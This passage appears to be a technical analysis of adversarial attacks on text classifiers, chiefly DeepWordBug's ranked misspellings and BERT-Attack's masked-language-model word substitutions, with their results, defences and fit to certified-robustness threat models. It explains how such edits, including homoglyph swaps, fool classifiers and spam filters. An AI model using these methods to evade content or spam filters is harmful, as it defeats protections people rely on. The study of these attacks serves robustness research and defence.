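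| How the attacker ranks tokens | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Replace-1 | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

Word-LSTM's accuracy fell most on AG's News, where Temporal Tail cut it from 90.5% to 21.3%. Random guessing among the four topics would get about 25% right.

Replace-1 doesn't come first on Word-LSTM, which is a little surprising because a misspelled word becomes the unknown token, so Replace-1 measures exactly what the first misspelling will do. However, it measures each word with all the others intact, and they no longer are after 20 misspellings. Temporal Tail's average lead also comes mostly from two datasets, AG's News and Enron. On the other six, the classifier's accuracy under the two scores differs by no more than about 3 percentage points.

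Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The code that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues released with *DeepWordBug* attacks 2,560 randomly chosen texts by default. If the experiments used that setting, sampling error alone could move an accuracy near 25% by nearly 2 points either way.

On Char-CNN, Temporal Head does no better than random choice. Both temporal scores ignore the text on one side of a token, which suits a network that processes text in order. A convolutional network responds to short stretches of characters wherever they occur, so a score that keeps the text on both sides probably identifies important tokens better. Char-CNN's smaller losses also make sense, because 30 edits remove 30 characters from its input but up to 30 whole words from Word-LSTM's.

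Gao and colleagues also compared their scores with a white-box ranking by gradient. On seven of the eight datasets, ranking by gradient reduced the Word-LSTM's accuracy by an average of 17%, compared with 67% for Temporal Tail. These averages leave out AG's News because its Word-LSTM entry is inconsistent: it lists an accuracy of 48.5% and a loss of 10.13%, but a fall from 90.5% to 48.5% is a loss of 46%. An attacker who could only query the model did much better than one with access to its gradients. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input, and replacing a word with the unknown token is a large change.

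### Thirty edits in a short text

A budget of 30 one-letter edits covers a larger share of a short text than of a long one. An average AG's News text has 40.6 words, so 30 edits can reach about 74% of them. An average Enron email has about 149 words, so the same budget reaches at most about 20% of them. The fall to 21.3% on AG's News therefore doesn't show that the classifier depended on a few fragile words, because the attack could misspell most of the words in an average text.

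This also makes the random baseline hard to believe. Misspelling words at random supposedly left Word-LSTM 89.3% accurate on AG's News, a drop of only 1.2 points. Some resilience is plausible, since a single word like "striker" or "shares" may be enough to identify a news topic, but choosing 30 of 40 words at random would remove all three of the most important words in about 40% of texts.

The shortest texts give a stronger reason for doubt. Gao and colleagues state in the notes to their code that the attack modifies every word when the number of edits exceeds the length of the text. For a news item of 30 words or fewer, random choice and careful ranking would then produce almost the same row of unknown tokens, and the classifier could do little better than guess. If it got 25% of those items right, a total loss of 1.2 points would mean that fewer than 2% of the texts were that short, even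 with no losses on the longer ones. That seems unlikely, given an average length of 40.6 words.

The Char-CNN result makes the figure look even stranger. Each text lost at most 30 characters, a milder change than losing 30 words, yet the model's accuracy under random choice fell further, from 90.0% to 82.4%. The random baseline may have run with a smaller budget, or many of its edits may have fallen on the padding that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Both explanations are guesses, but under either one the AG's News comparison probably exaggerates how much the ranking adds.

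Longer texts provide better evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Gao and colleagues altered 20 words per film review, or 9% of the average length of about 216 words. Choosing the words at random lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 86.3% to 84.0%, while choosing them by the Combined score lowered it to 41.6%. Losing a random 9% of a long review should do little harm, so the random result is believable here, and the large gap suggests that the ranking found words that mattered.

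### When the unknown token favours a class

In the Enron data, about 70% of the unknown tokens occur in spam, perhaps because spammers already misspell words to get past filters. A model can therefore learn to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam, whereas the explanation so far assumes that the unknown token is neutral and that a misspelling only removes evidence.

This probably explains why random misspelling did far more damage on Enron than elsewhere, lowering Word-LSTM's accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8%. It also fits the gas pipeline email. The attack increased the number of unknown words in that email from three to 17 out of 23, and the classifier's estimated probability of spam rose from 0.2% to 100%.

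A spammer wants the opposite result, which is to get spam past the filter. The bias makes this harder because each misspelling removes a suspicious word but adds a token that is itself suspicious. The attack can still work. In another example, misspelling only "news" and "thousands" in an advertisement for cheap loans lowered the spam probability from 99.95% to 13.56%. But DeepWordBug is better at getting legitimate mail blocked than at getting spam through, and a single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error.

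The bias may also explain why results differ between versions of the paper. The earlier version tested a score that deletes each word instead of replacing it with the unknown token. On Enron, attacks using this score left the LSTM at 82.2% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for the Combined score. In the later version, Replace-1 beat the Combined score on the same kind of data, lowering accuracy to 39.1% compared with 48.1%. Only Replace-1 reflects the unknown token's push towards spam. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the models and budgets also differed.

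Refusing to classify texts the classifier is unsure about wouldn't help much against DeepWordBug. Gao and colleagues found that in 90% of the successful attacks on Enron emails, the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker who can't query the target could train a similar classifier, attack that one and send the resulting texts to the target. Gao and colleagues tried this with four LSTMs, two that read the text in one direction and two that read it in both. One of each kind used embeddings from GloVe, a public table of word vectors. Texts produced by attacking one model reduced the accuracy of the others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

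In the earlier version's film review results, texts made to fool the one-directional LSTM without GloVe reduced its accuracy to 41.6%. On the same texts, the two-directional model without GloVe scored even lower, at 37.5%, while the two GloVe models scored 57.9% and 60.7%. Different embeddings evidently gave some protection, but not much.

However, all four models were LSTMs that read whole words and were trained on the same task. A word that influenced one model's prediction was likely to influence the others', and a misspelling could remove that word from the input of all four. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the same texts would fool a model that works with characters or pieces of words.

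### Retraining and spelling correction

One countermeasure is to train the classifier on attacked texts. Gao and colleagues produced 20,000 of them from part of the training data, added the originals and trained the model for ten more epochs (passes through the data). Its accuracy rose from about 12% to 62% on attacked texts and fell slightly on normal ones. Retraining can't recover an erased word, but it can teach the model to use the remaining words better and infer less from the unknown token.

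The test appears to use texts that the attack had already generated. A real attacker would rank the words again using the retrained model's outputs. Morris and colleagues tested this harder case on their film-review LSTM by regenerating the attacked texts periodically during training and then running a new attack on the finished model. Accuracy under attack rose from 23.46% to 35.07% after 20 epochs and to 44.74% after 75. The attack success rate fell from about 70% to 54% and then 39%. The 75 epochs of training also lowered accuracy on clean text from 77.30% to 73.16%.

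The protection also didn't extend to misspellings in general. Against another attack that swaps, deletes and inserts letters, the retrained models did slightly worse than the original, scoring 57.08% after 20 epochs and 58.28% after 75, compared with 59.01% before retraining. The two projects used different models and data, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but the results of Morris and colleagues are a good reason not to assume that a retrained classifier would keep 62% accuracy against a new attack.

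Correcting the spelling before classification is a more obvious defence. Gao and colleagues put a standard Python spelling corrector in front of a four-class Word-LSTM whose normal accuracy was 88.45%:

| Edit to each selected word | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy with spelling correction |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Swap two letters | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% |
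| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% |

The corrector repairs insertions best, perhaps because every letter of the original word is still there. Deletions lose information. Removing the "a" from "heart" leaves "hert", which could also be a misspelling of "hurt" or "her", and removing the "r" leaves "heat", which doesn't look like a mistake at all. With two letters missing from each word, the corrector recovers little, but people will have more trouble reading those words too. An attacker who wants to defeat spelling correction may therefore have to give up some of the readability that made misspelling attractive.

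Gao and colleagues also have reservations about the defence. The corrector they used can't process texts in batches, which slows down a service that handles large volumes. They suggest that an attacker could hide harmful content in a misspelling that the corrector removes, so that the classifier receives an ordinary message.

DeepWordBug's developers later added a fifth edit to their code, which replaces a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, and they say it performs best. A reader would hardly notice a Cyrillic "а" in "heart", and unlike a deletion, the swap can't produce another English word. Defenders could counter it by converting lookalikes back to ordinary letters before classification, which should be easier than guessing which letter is missing.

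## How BERT-Attack replaces words with a language model

BERT-Attack replaces whole words with other real words, so a spelling corrector has nothing to repair. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes the replacements from BERT, a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from their context in a very large collection of text. Further training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, turns BERT into a classifier. The attack's target is usually a fine-tuned BERT classifier, while the original BERT supplies the replacement words.

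Like DeepWordBug, BERT-Attack is black-box and relies on the target's class scores. The BERT model that supplies the replacement words is public, so the attacker can run it without querying the target.

### Ranking the words

The ranking works much like DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score. BERT has a mask token, which stands for a hidden word, and the attacker puts it in place of each word in turn. The importance score of word $w_i$ in sentence $S$ is

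$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\backslash w_i})$$

where $o_y$ is the target's score for the correct class $y$ and $S_{\backslash w_i}$ is the sentence with $w_i$ masked. Replace-1 uses the probability after softmax, while this formula uses the raw score. That can help against a very confident classifier, because hiding a word may lower the score noticeably while the probability stays near 100%. But the raw score for the correct class doesn't show whether a wrong class has gained.

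Only the top r percent of the words are eligible for replacement. The paper gives no value for r, but the code of TextAttack, a toolkit by Morris and colleagues, takes one from correspondence with the attack's author, who gave 40% for most datasets. According to the author, the limit hardly matters because most attacks need only a few changes. It mainly saves queries on texts that are hard to attack.

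### Why the word stays visible

BERT processes the original sentence once. At every position it outputs a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, and the attack keeps the K most likely entries as candidates. In the correspondence, K is 48.

BERT-Attack uses BERT, a masked language model, to suggest replacements, but leaves the chosen word visible instead of masking it. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT would predict from the context alone, and "dog" would fit just as well. When "cat" is visible, its embedding also influences the prediction, so the candidates tend to be closer to it in meaning. Leaving the words visible also takes less computation, because one run of BERT on the unmasked sentence gives candidates for every word, while masking would require a separate run for each word the attacker wants to replace.

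BERT often predicts the visible word itself, which is useless as a replacement. OpenAttack's version of the attack skips any candidate identical to the original word.

Because BERT-Attack runs BERT only once, on the original sentence, two replacements that each fit that sentence may not fit together. The attack doesn't update the candidates after a replacement. If "mind" has replaced "heart", the candidates for "special" still come from the sentence with "heart" in it. BERT also never scores the finished text. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, because earlier attacks spent a lot of time running a language model on each attempt.

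### Filters and split words

The attack removes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") from the candidates. For sentiment tasks, it also uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT's predictions, like embeddings, don't reliably separate synonyms from antonyms. If the attack replaced "good" with "bad", the classifier would be right to change its label.

OpenAttack's dictionary filter is off by default, so anyone who runs the tool on film reviews without turning the filter on may count some reversals of meaning as successful attacks.

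Rare words need separate treatment, because BERT splits them into pieces and makes a prediction for each piece. Suppose it splits "unmissable" into "un", "miss" and "able". With K candidates per piece, a word of $t$ pieces has $K^t$ possible replacements. At K = 48, that is 2,304 for two pieces and 110,592 for three. Most combinations are not words at all, so Li and colleagues use BERT to rank them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sequence is:

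$$\text{PPL}(h_1, \dots, h_t) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(h_i)\right)$$

Here $p(h_i)$ is the probability BERT gives to piece $h_i$. A low perplexity means the pieces are likely to occur together, and the attack keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity. So the claim that one run of BERT is enough holds only for words that BERT doesn't split.

OpenAttack avoids the enormous lists by taking four candidates per piece and ranking at most 24 combinations. It computes perplexity from the pieces alone, so the ranking can favour combinations that look like words but doesn't account for how well they fit the rest of the sentence.

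### The search, step by step

The attack starts with the most important word and tries its candidates one at a time, querying the target for each. If a candidate changes the label, the attack stops and returns the text. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's score the most, if any does, and moves to the next word on the list. The attack fails if it runs out of eligible words without changing the label.

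With r = 40%, the attack can change up to three of the nine words in the review "this film has a special place in my heart". Suppose masking "heart" lowers the positive score by 1.2, masking "special" by 0.9 and masking "place" by 0.6. The table shows how the search might go. The scores and candidates are invented, and a real attack would try many more candidates per word.

| Replacement tried | Positive score | Negative score | Result |
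|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | −0.4 | Positive |
| heart → soul | 1.9 | −0.3 | Not the best |
| heart → memory | 1.6 | 0.5 | Not the best |
| heart → mind | 1.4 | −0.1 | Kept |
| special → unique | 1.5 | 0.0 | Not the best |
| special → particular | 0.8 | 0.4 | Kept |
| place → spot | 0.6 | 0.7 | Negative, so the attack stops |

The result is "this film has a particular spot in my mind". Each replacement is reasonable by itself, but a reader may well doubt that the new sentence is still praise.

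The attack chose "mind" over "memory" because its rule uses only the positive score. This is a weakness, since "memory" would have brought the two scores closer together, leaving a margin of 1.1 instead of 1.5. An attack that compared probabilities would have chosen "memory", because with two classes the probability depends only on the margin.

BERT-Attack fits Zhang and colleagues' description of a multi-frame attack better than DeepWordBug does, because it stops as soon as it fools the classifier. Like DeepWordBug, it never updates its ranking of the words.

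Two details of OpenAttack's code can change what an experiment measures. Its ranking loop ends one word early, so the attack never replaces the last word of a text, which in the running review is "heart". This doesn't matter if the text ends with a full stop that counts as a separate word. OpenAttack also tests candidates in its working copy of the text. If no candidate lowers the probability, the last one it tried stays in the text, but OpenAttack doesn't count it as a changed word.

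### TextFooler, the baseline

Li and colleagues compare their attack mainly with TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had introduced a year earlier. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them instead of masking them. It then takes up to 50 near neighbours of each chosen word from a table of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together. These neighbours are the same in every sentence, whereas BERT's candidates depend on the context.

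TextFooler compensates with more checks. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. It also converts the old and new sentences into vectors with a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects the candidate if the two aren't similar enough. If several candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest similarity, whereas BERT-Attack takes the first that works. BERT-Attack also applies a similarity threshold, but only to the finished texts, according to the correspondence recorded in TextAttack.

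### What the attack achieved

Li and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per task. The four text-classification datasets were AG's News, Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and Fake, which contains long news articles that the classifier labels as genuine or fake. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for BERT-Attack and the second is for TextFooler. The number of words changed is the average percentage changed multiplied by the average text length.

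| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | After-attack accuracy | Percentage of words changed | Approximate number of words | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 157 | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 6 / 20 | 273 / 743 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 9 / 13 | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 7 / 9 | 213 / 357 |
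| Fake | 885 | 97.8% | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 10 / 104 | 1,558 / 4,403 |

BERT-Attack's success rate was about 95% on Yelp, 87% on IMDB, 89% on AG's News and 84% on Fake. It changed six to ten words on average, which makes it a multi-frame attack in practice, although some texts may have needed only one change.

BERT-Attack changed about ten words per article on the Fake dataset, the most of any dataset, but this was the lowest percentage (1.1%) because the articles are long. Text length differs by a factor of 20 across the datasets, while the number of words changed varies only between about six and ten. Li and colleagues take the low percentages on reviews as a sign that the classifier bases its decision on a few words. This is plausible, and the similar counts across datasets support it.

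After-attack accuracy is modestly lower with BERT-Attack than with TextFooler, by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points. With 1,000 texts, chance could explain part of a gap that size on any one dataset, though BERT-Attack did better on all four. The differences in queries and words changed are clearer. TextFooler needed about 1.7 to 2.8 times as many queries and, on the Fake articles, changed about ten times as many words.

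Some of that advantage may come from BERT-Attack's looser rules during the search. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity check, IMDB accuracy after the attack fell from 13.6% to 11.2% and the percentage of words changed fell from 6.1% to 4.0%. Both results are slightly better than BERT-Attack's 11.4% and 4.4%. TextFooler still needed nearly twice as many queries, and its average similarity score was lower (0.82 versus 0.86). So on IMDB, using BERT to generate candidates seems to have reduced the number of queries without making the attack more successful.

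TextFooler and BERT-Attack both did worst on the Fake dataset. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make the classifier label a genuine article fake, but that making it label a fake article genuine was much harder. The same imbalance could explain BERT-Attack's result.

BERT-Attack was also faster. It took 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 (about 43 minutes) for an older attack that used a genetic algorithm. On Yelp, the older attack made 6,137 queries per text and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 31.0%.

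### Short texts need fewer changes

Li and colleagues also tested natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They used the SNLI and MNLI datasets and attacked either the premise or the hypothesis, leaving the other unchanged.

The hypotheses average only 8 words in SNLI and 11 in MNLI. Attacks on them changed 12.4% and 8.8% of the words, or about one word per hypothesis. Many of those attacks must therefore have been word-level one-frame attacks. In one MNLI example, replacing "Some" with "Many" in the premise "Some rooms have balconies" changed the prediction for the hypothesis "All of the rooms have balconies off of them" from contradiction to neutral.

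TextFooler did better in one case, leaving 4.0% accuracy on SNLI hypotheses compared with BERT-Attack's 7.4%. BERT-Attack did better on the longer SNLI premises, leaving 16.1% compared with TextFooler's 20.8%. Li and colleagues argue that BERT's replacements are less reasonable in very short texts, which provide little context, and suggest combining the attack with ordinary synonym replacement.

### Which parts of the method matter

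To test the ranking, Li and colleagues changed the order in which the attack worked through the words of MNLI texts:

| Order of attack | After-attack accuracy | Percentage of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

Ranking the words helps, but the attack still works well without it. Even with the words in the worst possible order, BERT-Attack changed the label of about 68% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. DeepWordBug did far worse when it changed random words. BERT-Attack queries the target for every candidate, so it can find a harmful replacement even for a fairly unimportant word. It can also move on to another word if the first replacement isn't enough.

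Jin and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on TextFooler. They chose words at random but held the percentage of changed words fixed, so the attack couldn't make up for a poor choice by changing more words. Without ranking, after-attack accuracy rose from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG's News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI. Ranking therefore matters most when the attacker can change only a few words.

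The MNLI comparison may be inconsistent. The 7.9% and 8.8% in the first row match the main results for attacks on hypotheses, but that row's similarity score of 0.68 matches the main results for attacks on premises. If the other two rows are for premises, they should be compared with the after-attack accuracy of 11.9% for premises, and the benefit of ranking is about four points smaller than it appears.

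Increasing the number of candidates, K, gives the attack more words to try and raises its success rate. Li and colleagues expected a larger K to move the replacements further from the original meaning, but average similarity, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, fell by less than 2%. This is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved, since a whole-text score may barely change when a few words in a long review are replaced. Discarding candidates to which BERT assigned low probability reduced the average number of queries on IMDB only from 454 to 440, and raised after-attack accuracy from 11.4% to 12.4%.

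BERT-Attack is slightly more effective when it also attacks split words. When it skipped them, after-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI premises. Skipping them also shortened the run time on IMDB from 16.0 to 14.2 seconds per review.

### Attacks on other classifiers

The attack also works on models other than BERT. Li and colleagues used the same source of replacements against an LSTM that reads whole words. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 1.1% on Yelp, lower than the 5.1% for BERT, and from 89.8% to 10.2% on IMDB. BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, fell from 98.2% to 12.4% on IMDB, so its higher normal accuracy gave it little protection.

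The attack lowered the accuracy of ESIM, an LSTM-based classifier for sentence pairs, from 76.2% to 9.6% on MNLI, but it had to change 21.7% of the words, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Large. Li and colleagues suggest that ESIM is more robust because it encodes the two sentences separately, but they didn't test this explanation.

In all these experiments, the attack queried the classifier it was trying to fool. Texts made for one classifier worked much less well on another. Classifiers still correctly labelled 71% to 87% of the transferred texts on IMDB and 43% to 60% on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern for TextFooler, with 75% to 90% accuracy on transferred IMDB reviews and 49% to 68% on SNLI.

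DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred better than BERT-Attack's replacements, although Gao and colleagues tested only LSTMs and used different data. This is plausibly because BERT-Attack, unlike DeepWordBug, chooses each replacement for its effect on one particular classifier. It also stops as soon as that classifier's label changes, often by a small margin, so fooling another classifier may take more changes.

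### Retraining on the altered texts

Li and colleagues generated altered texts from the MNLI training data, used them to fine-tune the classifier further and attacked it again. Its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack also had to change 10.5% of the words, up from 8.8%.

The retrained classifier is harder to fool but still far from robust. The attack success rate fell from about 91% to 73%. TextFooler's results are similar. Retraining raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. In each case the classifier trained on examples from the same attack it later faced, which should favour the defence.

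### Later attacks

These results date from 2020, and the strongest targets were versions of BERT, which was then two years old. They show that the attack could defeat leading classifiers of that period, but they are a poor guide to its success against current models. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded that most of the word substitutions they examined didn't preserve the meaning of the text.

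Other attacks extended this idea. *BAE* (2020) uses BERT to insert words as well as replace them. CLARE (2020) can also merge neighbouring words, according to TextAttack's documentation. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), large language models such as GPT-4o write the altered text.

BERT-Attack is still a common point of comparison. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) calls it effective but objects that it takes candidates from an outside source instead of learning which changes exploit a particular target. The objection is fair about the candidates, because BERT generates the same words for a sentence whichever classifier is under attack. Only the ranking and the final choice depend on the target.

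## Where the per-token limit fits the two attacks and where it does not

DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack usually change several tokens, so both are multi-frame attacks in the ordinary sense. But Zhang and colleagues also assume that no token's embedding moves by more than ε. Neither attack enforces such a limit, so a changed word's new embedding can be any entry in the embedding table.

| | Model of Zhang and colleagues | DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack |
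|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The whole model, including its parameters | The class scores | The class scores |
| What the attacker changes | Embeddings | Letters within words | Whole words |
| Limit on how many tokens change | None | Edit budget B = 30, so at most 30 words | Word share r, 40% for most datasets |
| Limit on how far each embedding moves | ε = 0.03 or 0.05 | None | None |
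| Can the number of tokens change? | No | Yes, if the classifier splits words into pieces | Sometimes, if the classifier splits words into pieces |
| Limits in TextAttack's version | Not included | Edit distance of at most 30 | At most 40% of words, 48 candidates per word, sentence similarity of at least 0.2 |

The average IMDB film review has 215 words. The formal model lets an attacker shift all 215 embeddings by a small amount. DeepWordBug can misspell up to 30 of the words and BERT-Attack can replace up to 86, with no limit on how far the embeddings of the changed words move.

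In a comparison with earlier work, Gao and colleagues also list DeepWordBug's limit as an edit distance of the L0 type, which counts changes without measuring their size. The attack they list as L∞ in embedding space is an earlier white-box attack that shifts a word's embedding and then takes the nearest real word. It resembles Zhang and colleagues' model more closely than DeepWordBug or BERT-Attack does, although taking the nearest word can move the embedding outside the permitted ball.

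### The limits in TextAttack

TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug caps the edit distance at 30, leaves stop words alone and never edits the same word twice. For each word, it tries all four kinds of misspelling and keeps the best one. The published attack makes its edits without checking their effect, so TextAttack's version should be more effective with the same budget.

For BERT-Attack, TextAttack uses the 40% limit and the 48 candidates, and requires a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.2 between the old and new texts. The attack's author reported thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI. TextAttack uses 0.2 for every dataset because an attacker couldn't determine the right threshold from the training data. This is lenient, since the lowest average similarity Li and colleagues report for any dataset is 0.40. The code also lists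 no antonym filter.

Newer versions of TextAttack consider only eight candidates per word by default because 48 made the attack very slow. Two evaluations that used TextAttack's BERT-Attack may therefore have run attacks of quite different strength.

None of these settings limits how far a word moves in the target's embedding table. Of the 16 other attacks that Morris and colleagues list, four set a maximum embedding distance and a fifth sets a minimum similarity between embeddings. But the distance may come from a different table than the one the classifier uses. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses one table to decide which words count as similar and another for classification. Two words can be close in one table and more than ε apart in the other.

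### How far real edits move an embedding

When a misspelling turns a word into the unknown token, the size of the edit does not affect how far the embedding moves. Gao and colleagues thought such a simple attack would work because they expected the unknown token's embedding to be very different from the original word's.

By a rough calculation from Zhang and colleagues' settings, a misspelling that produces an unknown word almost certainly lies outside the threat model. For words missing from their table, they choose each number in the starting vector at random between −0.1 and 0.1. With ε = 0.03, the ball around any given word spans 0.06 in each dimension, so it covers at most 30% of that range. The chance that a random vector of 50 numbers falls inside the ball is therefore at most 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. For their toxic-comment models, with ε = 0.05 and 300 numbers per vector, it is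 at most 0.5³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. The calculation assumes that normalisation and training leave these vectors unchanged, but the probabilities are so small that the conclusion is fairly safe.

Replacement words are harder to judge because Zhang and colleagues don't report distances between the words in their table. They also don't give the formula they used to normalise the embeddings. If they scaled every vector to length 1, we can compare ε with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two such vectors with cosine similarity $c$ are a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart.

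For unit-length vectors of 50 numbers, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 allows a straight-line distance of at most $0.03\sqrt{50} \approx 0.21$, so a word within the limit must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.978 with the original. Even two words with a similarity of 0.9, which is high for different words, are 0.45 apart and differ in some dimension by at least 0.063, more than twice the limit.

The condition is looser for vectors of 300 numbers and ε = 0.05, where a similarity of 0.625 could be enough, but only if the vectors differed by exactly 0.05 in every dimension. If the differences were spread more naturally, say along a bell curve, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 would typically differ by about 0.08 in some dimension and would still exceed the limit.

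Normalising could also mean scaling each dimension to a standard deviation of 1. For 50-dimensional vectors, this makes the distances between words about seven times larger than scaling each vector to length 1 does, so the same ε covers even less. Either way, the ε-ball probably contains few real substitutes, and for many words it may contain none.

BERT-Attack has no reason to choose words that happen to lie inside, because BERT proposes its candidates without using the target's embedding table.

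### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that "good" lies at (0.50, 0.20). These are some possible replacements, with invented positions:

| Replacement | Embedding | ℓ∞ distance from "good" | Within ε = 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.52, 0.18) | 0.02 | Yes |
| bad | (0.55, 0.24) | 0.05 | No |
| excellent | (0.58, 0.15) | 0.08 | No |
| Unknown token | (0.00, 0.00) | 0.50 | No |

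If a classifier labels "a good film" correctly and is robust at ε = 0.03, an attacker can't fool it by replacing "good" with "great". The guarantee doesn't cover "excellent", although it is just as fair a substitute, or "goxd", if the model treats that as an unknown word.

Because the vocabulary is finite, a large enough ε covers every replacement that keeps the number of tokens the same, but raising ε also lets in words that reverse the meaning. The ball first includes "excellent" at ε = 0.08, and by then it also includes "bad". A classifier that is robust around "a good film" at that ε must also label "a bad film" positive.

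The conflict begins at a smaller ε. The point (0.525, 0.22) is halfway between "good" and "bad", 0.025 from each. Once ε reaches 0.025, the attacker can move either word to that point, making "a good film" and "a bad film" the same input. The classifier can give that input only one label, so it can't be robust around both texts. An ε of 0.03 is therefore already too large for the classifier to be robust on both reviews, even though it doesn't cover "excellent".

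Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and opposites may be further apart in them, but the constraint still applies. If changing one word reverses the correct label, a classifier can be robust around both versions only if ε is less than half the distance between the two words. No accurate classifier could be robust at an ε large enough to cover any substitution.

### When the number of tokens changes

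Many classifiers split a word they don't recognise into pieces, so a spelling mistake can add tokens. Suppose DeepWordBug changes "film" to "fxlm" in "this film has a special place in my heart" and the classifier splits the misspelling into "fx" and "lm". The review now has ten tokens instead of nine. The formal model fixes the number of tokens, so no value of ε covers this change.

Padding short texts to a fixed length, as classifiers often do, doesn't solve the problem. If both versions fill 12 positions, "lm" takes the position of "has", "has" takes the position of "a", and every later token in the review also moves by one. One wrong letter then counts as a change in nine positions, and most of those changes replace one word's embedding with an unrelated one.

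BERT-Attack causes this problem less often. When it attacks a BERT classifier and replaces a word that is a single token, the replacement is normally a single token too. When the original word is split into several tokens, the attack joins new tokens into a replacement, which the classifier may split differently. A classifier with a different vocabulary may also split a replacement that BERT treats as a single token.

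The recurrent networks that Zhang and colleagues test take whole words as input, so misspellings don't change the input length. The mismatch would matter more if someone applied the same threat model to BERT, which they mention as future work.

### What the per-token limit does well

A white-box guarantee also covers a black-box attacker who makes only the permitted changes, so the difference in what the attacker knows, listed in the first row of the comparison table, isn't a weakness of the formal model. The guarantee doesn't cover DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack because they produce texts that the permitted changes can't produce.

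The limit also makes the mathematics manageable. A nine-word review with 50 numbers per embedding has 450 numbers, so 900 lower and upper bounds describe every permitted change to it. A verifier can pass these bounds through a network layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues call extending their method to words and characters a challenging problem.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments stay within the same threat model, using only attacks that add noise to embeddings. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every number in the embeddings by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted set. The experiments also use a tool that automatically searches for the attack best suited to each defence. They don't include DeepWordBug or BERT-Attack, so the results don't show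 whether the trained classifiers would withstand either one.

### Lists of substitutes

Other threat models start from the words themselves. Jia and colleagues give the attacker a list of permitted substitutes for each word. If $L_t$ is the list for word $t$, including the word itself, the attacker may produce any text in

$$\{(w_1', \dots, w_T') : w_t' \in L_t \text{ for all } t\}$$

Every token may change at once, as in $\mathcal{S}_2$. Half of the IMDB reviews have at least 10³¹ permitted versions, about as many as 32 words would produce if each had eight substitutes.

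Jia and colleagues base their lists on an earlier attack that takes a word's eight nearest neighbours in a table designed to keep antonyms apart, then discards those that are too far away or that make the text much less likely according to a language model. Each replacement in that attack changes the lists for the remaining words, so it is hard to define everything the attacker could do. Jia and colleagues therefore make the lists depend only on the original text.

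BERT-Attack fits this definition well, because it also takes its candidates from the original sentence before replacing anything. With those candidates as the lists, the definition, which has no 40% limit, covers every text the published attack can produce and many more. One DeepWordBug edit can turn a five-letter word such as "heart" into any of 285 strings, but a word-level model with a single unknown token receives nearly all of them as that token. Adding the token to each list would cover them, apart from misspellings that are real words.

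A list is still a set of separate points, so Jia and colleagues enclose its embeddings in the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes. If $v(w)_j$ is number $j$ in the embedding of word $w$, the box runs in that dimension from

$$\min_{w \in L_t} v(w)_j \quad \text{to} \quad \max_{w \in L_t} v(w)_j$$

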